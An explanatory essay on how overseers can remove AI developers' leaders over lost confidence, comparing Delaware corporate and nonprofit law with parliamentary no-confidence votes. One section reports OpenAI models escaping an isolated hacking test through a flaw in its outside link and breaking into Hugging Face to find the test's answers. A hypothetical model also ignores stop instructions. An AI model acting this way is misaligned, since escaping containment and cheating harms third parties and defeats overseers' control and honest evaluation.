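# How overseers can remove the leaders of AI developers over lost confidence, without a court case

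## What removal for lost confidence is, and how it differs from legal liability

Removal for lost confidence means that overseers dismiss a leader because they no longer trust the leader's judgement or candour. They do not have to prove that the leader broke a law or a duty. Parliaments remove prime ministers this way, by a vote of no confidence, and company boards can often remove chief executives in much the same way. Under legal liability, someone brings a claim, a court or tribunal hears evidence, and the accused person is liable only for a breach that the evidence proves.

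The distinction matters for AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The people overseeing a developer's chief executive may doubt how he or she handles a dangerous technology long before anyone suffers harm or breaks a rule.

### Who directs a company

Shareholders own a company's shares and elect its directors, who together form the board. Officers, above all the chief executive, run the company from day to day under the board. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs how these groups relate. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, the board manages or directs the business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, calls shareholders' rights over operations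 "attenuated". Shareholders cannot simply order a chief executive to delay a product, for example. The board hires and fires officers, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the state's corporate law.

One person can hold several of these roles. A chief executive often sits on the board, and a founder may hold enough votes to choose the other directors.

A nonprofit also has a board and officers, but it has no shareholders to vote directors out, so many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. It must spend its money on a stated mission and may not pay out its surplus to the people who control it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company.

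A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter sets out this duty. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

Outsiders cannot enforce that duty. Directors have no legal duty to the people their decisions affect, and only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares may sue over how directors strike the balance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, which makes a 2% holding worth about $17 billion. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

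### What a safety concern is

A safety concern about an AI developer is a doubt about whether the company takes enough care with models that could do serious damage, or whether its leader is honest with overseers about the risks. The conduct that raises the concern may be legal. For example, a chief executive might release a model before testing ends, overrule the company's own specialists, or drop a public promise. An index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

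KQED's article mainly covers a July 2026 incident in OpenAI's testing of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking other computers, and was running them in an isolated test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the environment's one link to the outside, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

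Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in under that law. A director could still reasonably ask whether the people in charge had taken enough care.

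### Grounds and deciders

Ways of removing a leader differ in what grounds they require and who decides. Some require no grounds, some require the remover to state a reason, and some require someone to prove a fault. The decision may rest with people casting votes, an administrator (an official or a public agency), or a court.

| Grounds needed | A vote decides | An administrator decides | A court decides |
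|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vote of no confidence; at-will dismissal of a chief executive by the board | At-will dismissal of an agency head by a president | – |
| A stated reason | Impeachment on a loosely worded ground | A regulator's finding of unfitness, usually open to appeal | – |
| A proven fault | Impeachment for a crime or serious misconduct | Removal for cause, which a court can review | Shareholder lawsuit |

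Abebe (2022), in *Removal of Presidents*, a handbook for people who draft constitutions, calls votes of no confidence purely political. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister through its regular procedures, without a supermajority. Similarly, a board that may dismiss its chief executive at will needs only a majority of its directors, and they don't need a reason. They might use this power because they have lost confidence in the executive, but they could also use it because sales are falling or because they dislike the executive personally.

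Some bodies vote on confidence but tie the vote to specific grounds. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted a rule under which it may dismiss a president who has lost its confidence, either because the president no longer meets the conditions for the office or because the president has committed serious misconduct under the code of conduct.

Impeachment is the procedure a legislature uses to remove a president or other high official for wrongdoing. According to Abebe, most constitutions require a serious violation of the constitution or other laws, and the decision often requires supermajority votes in two separate bodies. In some countries, a court must also confirm that the grounds exist.

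The drafters of the US Constitution argued over how broad the grounds for impeachment should be. The Heritage Foundation's *Standards for Impeachment* recounts that George Mason proposed adding "maladministration", meaning bad government, and that James Madison objected that this would make the president dependent on the Senate. Madison said so vague a term would amount to "a tenure during pleasure of the Senate", as quoted in RealClearHistory's *What Would Founding Fathers Have Thought of Abuse of Power?* (2020). Mason then offered "high Crimes and Misdemeanors", and the convention accepted it. This account rests on Madison's own notes, and Bunk's *Madison’s Notes Don’t Mean What Everyone Says They Mean* disputes the usual reading of them. Whichever reading is right, impeachment becomes a vote of no confidence if its grounds are loose enough.

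Several countries allow a president to be removed on loosely defined grounds, such as "betrayal of public trust" in the Philippines and "poor performance" in Argentina. Abebe finds no evidence that such wording has led to more frequent impeachment proceedings, and sees a possible advantage in it, because a legislature can replace a president who has lost the support needed to govern but has committed no specific offence. Ecuador allows removal for "severe political crisis or internal unrest", but reduces the risk of abuse by restricting how the National Assembly can use this power. The Assembly needs a two-thirds majority, can try only once in a legislative term and only before the president's third year in office, and must face new elections if it succeeds.

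Removal for cause is valid only if the remover shows a stated fault or unfitness. A regulator's finding of unfitness is a public agency's decision that someone fails a legal test for holding a post. This power is best known from banking. In a shareholder lawsuit, investors, often acting on behalf of the company, ask a court to hold directors or officers liable for breaching their duties.

### Why liability fits safety concerns badly

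Lawsuits usually follow harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of endangering the public. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations into the summer's hacks, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds a claim that the company deceived people about safety. Florida's suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that Altman and the company ignored safety warnings from inside and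 outside. These allegations concern existing products and past incidents, whereas an overseer who fears what a leader will do next year has nothing comparable to bring to court.

The plaintiff must also prove the claim. In an American civil case, this ordinarily means showing only that the claim is more likely true than not, but corporate law makes the claim itself hard to establish. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* separates the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to behave, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues them. In Delaware, the standard of review is far more forgiving than the standard of conduct.

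The main reason is the business judgement rule. A court will not second-guess a decision, even an unwise one, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they made it with due care and in good faith. Directors fail the test of due care only if they are grossly negligent, which the State of Delaware explains as departing drastically from what a careful director would do. A company's charter may also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

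The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, has said that it rarely holds directors liable for breaching the duty of care. It made the remark in a case over the Walt Disney Company's hiring and dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz, though it let that claim go forward. In the same court's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), shareholders accused a health care company's directors of poor oversight. The court considered the directors protected because they had apparently followed procedures to inform themselves about the contracts in question.

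Directors of a public benefit corporation are also protected by statute. It treats them as having met their duties in any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling on the subject, from July 2026. A financing deal stood to raise some investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the committee of directors who had negotiated it. The court applied the statutory protection and dismissed the claims. That dispute was about money, and no court has yet ruled on a similar one about safety. But releasing a model early to earn revenue is also a balancing decision, so the same protection would probably apply.

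The business judgement rule also protects a board that dismisses its chief executive. Choosing officers is a business decision, so courts will not normally punish directors for keeping a reckless leader or for firing a careful one.

Lawsuits are also slow, and they can end without a ruling on the merits. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, seeking Altman's removal among other things. The case reached a jury in May 2026. Over three weeks of testimony, some witnesses called Altman dishonest. The jury then took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's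 complaint was more about OpenAI's structure than its safety practices, and a plaintiff who sued in time might have obtained a ruling. Even so, two years of litigation did not resolve whether Altman was trustworthy.

### What proof protects against

Requiring proof is useful because a claim of lost confidence can hide any motive, including a bad one. The US Supreme Court dealt with such a case in 2026.

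In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". A housing official had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, and Trump wrote to her that he lacked confidence in her integrity. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices left her in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to reply. They wrote that the key issue was whether the stated cause implied "unfitness for the place" or was a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Without such a limit, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

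This protection can keep an unfit person in office while the facts are in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the justices did not decide whether the president had cause, since no court had yet established the facts. Ten months after the attempted dismissal, Cook was still in her post and the accusation was still unresolved.

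On the same day, the court reached the opposite result for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. It held, six to three, that Congress may not require the president to have cause for removing the agency's commissioners. The court reasoned that the commissioners wield the president's own executive power and must answer to him for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar agencies without cause.

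Neither ruling binds a company, but the contrast is useful. A central banker must sometimes defy the person who wants to remove her, while a chief executive runs the company on the board's behalf. This suggests that there is a stronger case for requiring proof before removing those who oversee an AI developer than before removing the person who leads it.

A board impatient for revenue could dismiss a cautious chief executive for delaying a release, and could explain the decision in the same words that a worried board would use to dismiss a reckless one. If the board gives no reasons, employees and investors also have nothing to judge the dismissal by. Giving the leader notice and a chance to reply would be a simple, partial remedy. The hearing that the justices required for Cook need not resemble a trial and may take place entirely in writing, so an overseer could offer something similar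 without having to prove a breach.

### An invented example: Larkfield

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield is a Delaware public benefit corporation. A committee of its senior safety staff reviews every new model. In March the committee asks for six more weeks of testing before a release, but the chief executive releases the model on schedule. In June the committee asks the company to hold back a second model until engineers understand why the model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. The chief executive overrules the committee again. Company policy allows this if the chief executive tells the board, but it sets no deadline for doing so. The directors hear about both decisions in September. No law forbade either release, and nothing has gone wrong yet.

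The directors can dismiss the chief executive at will. They must inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflicting interest, but they do not have to show that either model was dangerous. Their reason might simply be that they can no longer rely on hearing bad news in time.

If Larkfield had promised to remove its chief executive only for cause, a tribunal could rule either way on whether it had cause. The policy permitted both overrides. The late report is the better ground for removal, but the policy set no deadline.

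A regulator could remove an AI company's leaders only if a law gave it that power, as banking law does for banks. Votes of no confidence and impeachment are government procedures, so Larkfield would have to write its own version into its governing documents.

A shareholder lawsuit would almost certainly fail. The plaintiffs would need 2% of the shares, could not show a loss, and would have to overcome both the business judgement rule and the extra protection for public benefit corporations. Their chances would improve if the second model later caused damage, but by then it would be too late to prevent that damage by removing the chief executive.

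That leaves the board. If the directors decide not to act, the shareholders can try to elect others who will, but they will fail if the chief executive has voting control, meaning enough votes to decide the election alone.

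## How parliaments withdraw confidence

In a parliamentary system, voters elect a parliament, and the parliament decides who governs. A government stays in office only while a majority of members supports it, or at least tolerates it. *The Status and Effect of Confidence Motions and the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* (2018), a report by a House of Commons committee, describes this as the principle that determines the relationship between parliament and government. A vote of no confidence tests whether the support still exists. If it doesn't, the prime minister and the other ministers normally leave office together.

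### From motion to result

Members first table a motion, which means formally submitting a text for a vote. In Britain, the text is usually one sentence stating that the House of Commons has no confidence in the government. The Institute for Government, a British research organisation, explains in *Confidence motions and parliament* that the government, by convention, promptly finds time for a vote on a motion from the official opposition, the largest party outside government. Smaller parties can table motions too, but these rarely reach a vote unless the official opposition backs them.

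Britain has no fixed waiting period between a no-confidence motion and the vote. In January 2019 the Commons rejected Theresa May's most important policy, her Brexit deal, by 230 votes, with 118 Conservatives voting against it. The Labour opposition tabled a motion of no confidence that evening. The Commons voted the next day, and May won by 325 to 306 because the Conservatives who opposed her deal still preferred her government to an election.

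Most other parliaments require a minimum number of signatures on the motion and a delay before the vote. The delay lets absent members return, gives the government time to bargain, and makes a sudden quarrel less likely to bring it down.

A British government that loses a confidence vote must either resign in favour of another government or seek an election, according to UK Parliament's *Confidence motion*. The prime minister seeks an election by asking the monarch to dissolve parliament, as the House of Commons Library's *Dissolution of Parliament* (2023) describes. Of the last four British governments to lose, those of 1895 and January 1924 resigned, and those of October 1924 and March 1979 called elections. The Institute for Government thinks a prime minister today would be more likely to choose an election than to hand power to the opposition.

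| Parliament | Who can bring a motion | Shortest wait before the vote | Votes needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | In practice, the official opposition | None fixed | More for than against | The government resigns or seeks an election |
| German Bundestag | A quarter of members | 48 hours | A majority of all members, for a named successor | The successor becomes chancellor |
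| Spanish Congress | A tenth of members | 5 days | A majority of all members, for a named successor | The successor becomes prime minister |
| French National Assembly | A tenth of members | 48 hours | A majority of all members | The government resigns and the president appoints a new prime minister |
| European Parliament | A tenth of members | 3 days | Two-thirds of votes cast, and a majority of all members | The whole European Commission resigns |

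Some rules also limit repeat attempts. Spanish members who sign a failed motion cannot sign another in the same parliamentary session, and a French member can ordinarily sign only three in a session.

### Why a parliament needs no grounds

A prime minister holds office only while parliament supports them, so members can remove one without proving wrongdoing. They can also combine different kinds of complaint. In October 2026 the Czech opposition attacked Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's government over its growing budget deficit and possible conflicts of interest, according to the Associated Press' *Czech Prime Minister Andrej Babiš’s government survives no-confidence vote* (2026). The opposition didn't have to show, as it would in court, that the conflicts were real or that the deficit broke any law. It needed the votes of 101 of the 200 members, and the motion failed with 83.

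Losing office this way is also not a punishment. Defeated ministers pay no fine, usually keep their seats and can return to government. James Callaghan, the British prime minister who lost a confidence vote in 1979, then led the opposition for more than a year. It is reasonable to require less proof when the person removed loses only a job that was always conditional.

To discourage members from abusing this freedom, parliaments rely mostly on the design of the vote and on members having to seek re-election themselves.

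### How to count the people who don't take sides

*Investiture and Removal of Governments* (Louwerse, 2024) sorts the removal rules of 29 European democracies into four types. Three of the types differ only in how they treat members who abstain or are absent. Suppose, in a parliament of 100 members, 48 vote to remove the government, 37 vote to keep it, 10 abstain and 5 are absent.

- Under a relative majority, only votes for and against count. The government falls by 48 to 37. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands use this rule.
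- Under an absolute majority of votes, abstentions count for the government. It still falls, by 48 to 47.
- Under an absolute majority of members, absences count for the government too. It survives by 52 to 48. France and Sweden use this rule.

The fourth type is the constructive vote, which counts only if it elects a named successor at the same time. No democratic country requires more than a majority of all members.

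The choice of voting rule can decide who governs. ITV's *A history of confidence votes in the House of Commons* (2019) recounts that Callaghan's Labour government lost by 311 votes to 310 on 28 March 1979. One Labour member was too ill to attend. Callaghan would have survived under the French rule, which requires a majority of all members, because the Commons then had 635 seats and his opponents would have needed 318 votes. Instead he called an election, which Margaret Thatcher won.

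Louwerse also found that where a new government must win a demanding vote to take office, removing it is usually hard as well. Both are easier in Britain, where Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak became prime minister in 2022 without a Commons vote, and a bare majority of those voting could have removed either of them.

### Naming the successor first

The constructive vote comes from Germany. Under the Weimar Republic (1919–1933), parties that agreed on nothing else could together bring down a government and then fail to form another. Article 67 of the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, therefore lets the Bundestag remove a chancellor only by electing a new one with a majority of all its members.

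The Bundestag first tried this at national level in April 1972. The opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, needed 249 votes to replace Chancellor Willy Brandt and got 247. Members voted in secret, and East Germany's former spy chief, Markus Wolf, later said his service had bribed one opposition member. Brandt kept his job but could hardly govern. The next day, his office's budget failed on a 247 to 247 tie. He eventually called a confidence vote and arranged to lose it so that the president could dissolve the Bundestag. He won the election that November.

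The only successful vote took place on 1 October 1982. The Free Democrats, a small party in Helmut Schmidt's coalition, had changed sides, and Helmut Kohl won 256 votes, seven more than he needed to replace Schmidt as chancellor.

Spain copied the constructive rule, and one of its six motions between 1980 and 2023 succeeded. In May 2018 a court found that the governing People's Party had profited from a bribery scheme, and doubted that the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, had testified truthfully. It did not convict Rajoy. The Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, tabled a motion the next day, and a week later Congress elected him in Rajoy's place by 180 votes to 169. Congress did not have to wait for appeals against the court's ruling. The constructive rule ensured that a successor was ready, but it did not give him a majority for his policies. Sánchez's own party had only 84 of the 350 seats,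 and he called an election after Congress rejected his budget in February 2019.

A constructive motion can also fail because the opposition's candidate appeals to too few people. In November 2026 a Polish opposition group proposed Marek Jurek, a former speaker of parliament, to replace Prime Minister Donald Tusk. EconoTimes' *Polish Prime Minister Tusk Keeps Government After 242-200 Vote* (2026) reports that the motion won 200 of the 231 votes it needed. Tusk would have survived under the British rule too, since 242 members voted against the motion.

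In Israel, a no-confidence motion must also include a document setting out the replacement government and who would hold each post, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The prospective prime minister must sign it, and all the proposed ministers must have agreed to serve.

*L'elisir di lunga vita* (Improta 2022) compared how long governments survived in different multiparty democracies. It drew on a framework by Tal Lento and Reuven Hazan, which scores no-confidence rules on how hard they make it to start a motion and to win one. Governments protected by a constructive vote faced a lower risk only of discretionary endings, meaning those that politicians chose rather than those forced on them by events such as a scheduled election. This is what one would expect if the rule itself helped governments survive. However, countries that use constructive votes also tend to make new governments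 win a demanding vote before taking office, so some of these governments' stability may come from starting with firmer support.

A government that lasts longer is not necessarily better. The same rule that stops a reckless majority from creating chaos can also keep a leader in office when most members distrust that leader but cannot agree on a successor.

### France and the European Parliament

Article 49 of the French constitution provides several ways to hold a vote on whether the government keeps the National Assembly's confidence. The prime minister can ask the Assembly for its confidence, and loses if more members vote against than for. A tenth of the members can also sign a motion of censure. Members must then wait 48 hours before voting, and only votes in favour are counted, so absent members help the government. The prime minister can also declare a bill passed without a vote, unless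 members file a censure motion within 24 hours and then pass it.

Michel Barnier used this last power in December 2024 to try to pass a social security budget. The left and the far right wanted different budgets, but both voted for censure. The motion needed 288 votes and got 331, and Barnier's government became the first in France to fall to a censure motion since 1962. He would probably have survived under a constructive rule, because the two sides would not have agreed on a replacement.

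His fall left the same three hostile blocs in the Assembly, because President Emmanuel Macron had dissolved it in June 2024 and the constitution bars a second dissolution within a year of the resulting election. Macron appointed François Bayrou as the next prime minister. In September 2025 Bayrou asked for a vote of confidence in his plan to cut public debt and lost by 364 to 194, becoming the first prime minister to lose that kind of vote since the constitution took effect in 1958. By then Macron could have called an election, but he appointed another prime minister instead.

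The European Parliament can remove the European Commission, the European Union's executive, but only with an unusually large majority. A censure motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must also make up a majority of all members, or 361 out of 720. A successful motion removes the whole Commission, so members cannot use it against the president alone.

In July 2025 Gheorghe Piperea, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, led a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission. One of its main complaints was that the Commission had withheld text messages between von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer about vaccine purchases. The motion failed by 360 votes to 175, with 18 abstentions, so it would also have failed under a simple majority rule. Two more motions failed that October. Still, the low threshold for starting a motion meant that von der Leyen had to answer the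 complaints in a public debate.

### What the threat does

Only about 5% of no-confidence motions in advanced parliamentary democracies since 1960 have ended a government, according to Laron Williams's *Unsuccessful Success*. It argues that oppositions propose them anyway because a motion is a good way to tell voters that the government is incompetent, and its data from 20 democracies support this explanation. *Cabinet Reshuffles and Parliamentary No-Confidence Motions* (Fleming, González-Bustamante and Schleiter, 2022) found a similar pattern in 16 countries. Where one opposition party was the obvious alternative government, a motion became more likely after a cabinet reshuffle, which often exposes failures or quarrels.

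A motion of no confidence can damage a government even when it fails. *Motions of no confidence can negatively impact upon the public's view* (Williams and Somer-Topcu, 2014) uses Denmark in 1974 as its main example. Poul Hartling's minority government narrowly survived a motion during an economic downturn, but the vote showed that he could not get his economic programme through parliament, and he called an election.

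The 5% figure also leaves out leaders who resign because they know they would lose. In January 1999 the European Parliament failed to censure the Commission led by Jacques Santer, by 232 votes to 293, but the pressure led to an independent inquiry into fraud and favouritism. When the inquiry published a damning report in March, it became clear that a second motion would pass, and the whole Commission resigned that night, before a second vote was held.

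Leaders can also use the threat of a confidence vote to win support for a policy. In July 1993 the British prime minister, John Major, lost a vote on his policy towards the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, because rebels in his Conservative Party voted with the opposition. He immediately called a vote of confidence on the same policy and said he would hold an election if he lost. Polls predicted that the Conservatives would lose an election, so the rebels gave in, and Major won by 339 to 299. *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies* (Huber, 1996) uses this case to introduce a mathematical model of such threats.

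In the model, the prime minister makes a final offer, a policy *x*. If the majority refuses, the government falls and the existing policy *q* stays in force. Bringing the government down also costs a member something, *c*, such as the risk of losing a seat in an early election. If *u* measures how much a member likes each policy, the member will accept the offer whenever

*u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*q*) − *c*.

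A member who values the existing policy at 10 and would lose 4 from an election will accept any offer worth at least 6. The prime minister can choose his or her favorite among the policies that every member of the majority would accept. The more the majority would lose if the government fell, the more the prime minister can demand.

Huber argues that members of parliament can't use a no-confidence motion the way a prime minister uses a confidence vote. Their motion can remove a government but doesn't enact any policy, whereas a prime minister can make staying in office depend on the passage of a specific bill. Members know this, so they adjust their demands even when no one calls a vote. The same logic would apply to a chief executive who offered the directors a choice between approving a release and finding someone else to run the company.

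*Cohesion in Legislatures and the Vote of Confidence Procedure* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) explains why coalitions stay together when losing a vote on a bill can bring down the government. Each vote on a bill is then partly a vote on who will control parliament's agenda afterwards, so coalition members have a reason to support bills they dislike to keep that control. This makes government more orderly, but it also means a vote for the leader isn't always a sign of trust.

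Stricter rules for no-confidence motions may also reduce conflict between the opposition and the government. *Government–Opposition Relations and the Vote of No-Confidence* (2024) examined how 59 opposition parties in 16 countries voted, and found less conflict where these motions were harder to start and to win. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because countries with a cooperative political culture may be more willing to adopt strict rules.

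### Boris Johnson in 2022

Boris Johnson was forced out as British prime minister a month after winning a confidence vote. His party, not Parliament, held that vote under private rules.

By the spring of 2022 many Conservative MPs no longer trusted Boris Johnson, the British prime minister. Government staff had held parties during the covid lockdowns. Johnson had told the Commons that everyone had followed the rules, and the police had then fined him for attending a gathering. The party's rules required a vote on its leader if 15% of its MPs, at the time 54 of 359, asked for one in confidential letters. Enough of them did, and Johnson won the secret ballot on 6 June by 211 votes to 148. The rules then barred another vote on his leadership for a year.

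On 30 June Chris Pincher resigned from his job helping to manage discipline among Conservative MPs, after reports that he had groped two men. Johnson had appointed him in February. The prime minister's office first said that Johnson had not known of any specific allegations when he made the appointment. On 5 July Simon McDonald, formerly the top official at the Foreign Office, wrote in a public letter that Johnson had been briefed in person about an earlier complaint, which an investigation had upheld. Johnson's office then said that he had forgotten.

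That evening the health secretary, Sajid Javid, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, resigned within minutes of each other. Javid wrote in his resignation letter that Johnson had lost his confidence. About 60 ministers, ministerial aides and other office-holders resigned over the next two days. Johnson tried to replace them, but his new education secretary, Michelle Donelan, resigned less than 48 hours after taking the job, and his new chancellor, Nadhim Zahawi, publicly told him to go. Conservative MPs were also preparing to elect a new committee that could have abolished the one-year protection.

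Johnson announced his resignation on 7 July, 31 days after winning the ballot. He stayed on as caretaker until 6 September, when Liz Truss, the new party leader, replaced him.

The Commons never voted Johnson out. Labour tabled a motion of no confidence in him and his government, but the government refused to give it debating time. The Institute for Government notes that a motion aimed at an individual, even the prime minister, is not entitled to priority. The government put forward its own motion and won it by 349 to 238 on 18 July. Conservative MPs wanted to replace the prime minister but keep their party in power.

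Johnson's case is close to the removal of a leader over lost confidence in his candour. The final dispute was about whether ministers could believe what his office told them, and they acted on their own judgement without waiting for a formal finding. The year's protection stopped his critics from holding another ballot, but ministers could still refuse to work for him. The resignations worked because there were so many in such a short time. Ministers also lost fairly little by resigning, since they gave up a government salary but remained members of parliament, whereas an employee who resigns in protest usually loses the whole job.

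### What parliaments have and what companies have

Removing a government by vote is fairly safe because other institutions limit the damage. Companies have some of these institutions, but usually in a weaker form.

The members of parliament who vote on a government are elected, and they usually vote in public. British voters, for example, can look up how their MP voted. A secret ballot, like Germany's in 1972, makes bribery easier because nobody can identify the bribed voter. Company directors may also be elected, but by shareholders, whose votes are in proportion to their shares. Boards are small and meet in private, and outsiders often never learn who voted for a dismissal or why. Shareholders' meetings are more open, and under German company law a shareholders' vote of no confidence can justify dismissing a manager. Neither a board nor a shareholders' meeting represents the public, which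 may bear much of the risk from an AI developer's decisions.

Parliaments also tend to have a successor ready. In Britain, the leader of the opposition has a team that follows each government department and could take over at once. The constructive vote makes a ready successor a legal requirement. A well-run board prepares a successor, but a company has no organised group whose job is to be ready to replace its management. The natural candidates are the chief executive's deputies, who may be loyal to the person the board wants to remove.

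After a change of government, most of the state's employees keep their jobs. British civil servants serve whichever government holds office, so those who had worked for Callaghan went on to work for Thatcher. When Barnier fell, his ministers stayed on to handle routine business, and parliament passed a special law so that the state could keep collecting taxes. A company's staff have no comparable duty to remain. The chief executive may have hired many of them, their shares may lose value if he or she leaves, and a competitor may offer them jobs. Like Johnson's ministers, they might walk out, but in support of the leader rather than to force him or her out.

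Finally, an election can settle a deadlock between parliament and government. Brandt's victory in November 1972 ended months of stalemate, whereas France had to wait in December 2024 because the president could not call an election. In an ordinary company, shareholders can settle a disputed dismissal by electing new directors. But if the chief executive has voting control, that election gives the decision back to the person the board tried to remove. A nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors has no electorate to settle the dispute.

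## Who may dismiss directors and chief executives under company and nonprofit law

Under company law, the board can dismiss officers, such as the chief executive, but directors are dismissed by whoever elects them, usually the shareholders. If the chief executive is also a director, overseers may need both kinds of dismissal to remove him or her completely.

### How a Delaware board dismisses an officer

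Under section 142 of the Delaware Code, officers serve for the term that the board or the bylaws set, unless they resign or the company removes them earlier. Bylaws are a company's internal rules, which rank below its charter. The section lists no grounds for removal. The board fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide otherwise. Directors can appoint a successor at the same meeting where they dismiss a chief executive, but they don't have to, unlike the German Bundestag, which can vote out a chancellor only by electing a new one.

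A board can dismiss a chief executive with very few votes. By default, a majority of the directors must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present decides. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented AI developer, has seven directors, including the chief executive. Four votes are enough if all seven attend, and three are enough if only four attend. Larkfield's bylaws could lower the attendance requirement to a third of the board, so that three directors could meet and two of them could dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws could also raise the majority needed.

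The charter may give some directors more votes than others. If Larkfield's charter gave the chief executive seven votes and each of the other six directors one, the chief executive alone could defeat any motion for dismissal.

Directors can also act without meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing or electronically. A chief executive who sits on the board can block this by refusing, so the other directors have to hold a meeting, which can be by video call.

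### How Delaware shareholders dismiss directors

Section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against removal, just as a member's absence from a French censure vote helps the government. If holders of only 70% of the shares vote, removal requires about 71% of their votes.

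Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a company's board. According to the article, the court reasoned that a director stays in office until a successor takes over or the director resigns or is removed, and that only shareholders can remove a director.

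A chief executive whom the board dismisses keeps any seat they hold on the board, and can still attend meetings and vote on company decisions. As a precaution, a company can have a new chief executive sign a resignation from the board that takes effect on dismissal. Delaware law allows a resignation to depend on a future event, but it expressly allows an irrevocable resignation only where a director fails to win a specified vote for re-election. A chief executive who saw a dismissal coming might therefore be able to withdraw the letter.

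The charter can also let the holders of one class of shares elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, however many other shareholders oppose them. A company can use such provisions to place an overseer above its board, as OpenAI has done with a foundation and Anthropic with a trust.

### Staggered boards and cumulative voting

Delaware law makes two exceptions to removal without cause. One is for staggered (or "classified") boards, whose directors serve overlapping terms, usually of three years, so that shareholders elect only a third of them each year. Shareholders can remove these directors early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

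Companies use staggered boards mainly to resist takeovers. A buyer who acquires most of the shares must still win two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Up to 13 months can pass between annual meetings, according to *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016), and few buyers will keep an offer open that long.

The same delay would protect a board that had dismissed a popular chief executive. If Larkfield has nine directors in three classes, and they dismiss the chief executive a month after an annual meeting, angry shareholders might have to wait up to 12 months to replace three directors and up to 13 more to replace another three. The new chief executive could therefore have as much as 25 months before shareholders replaced a majority of the board. Shareholders could try to show cause for removing directors sooner, but they would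 probably struggle if their only complaint was that the directors had made an honest judgement about safety.

A staggered board is no more likely to be careful, though. If the directors ignore the chief executive's recklessness, their staggered terms also delay shareholders who want to replace the board.

A Delaware company that elects its whole board every year cannot limit the removal of directors to cause. The charter and bylaws of VAALCO, an energy company, did so although its board was not staggered, and the board announced that any attempt to remove directors without cause would be void. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified* (2016) reports that the court held the restriction invalid in December 2015. The judge, Travis Laster, read section 141(k) as a firm rule with only the exceptions it lists.

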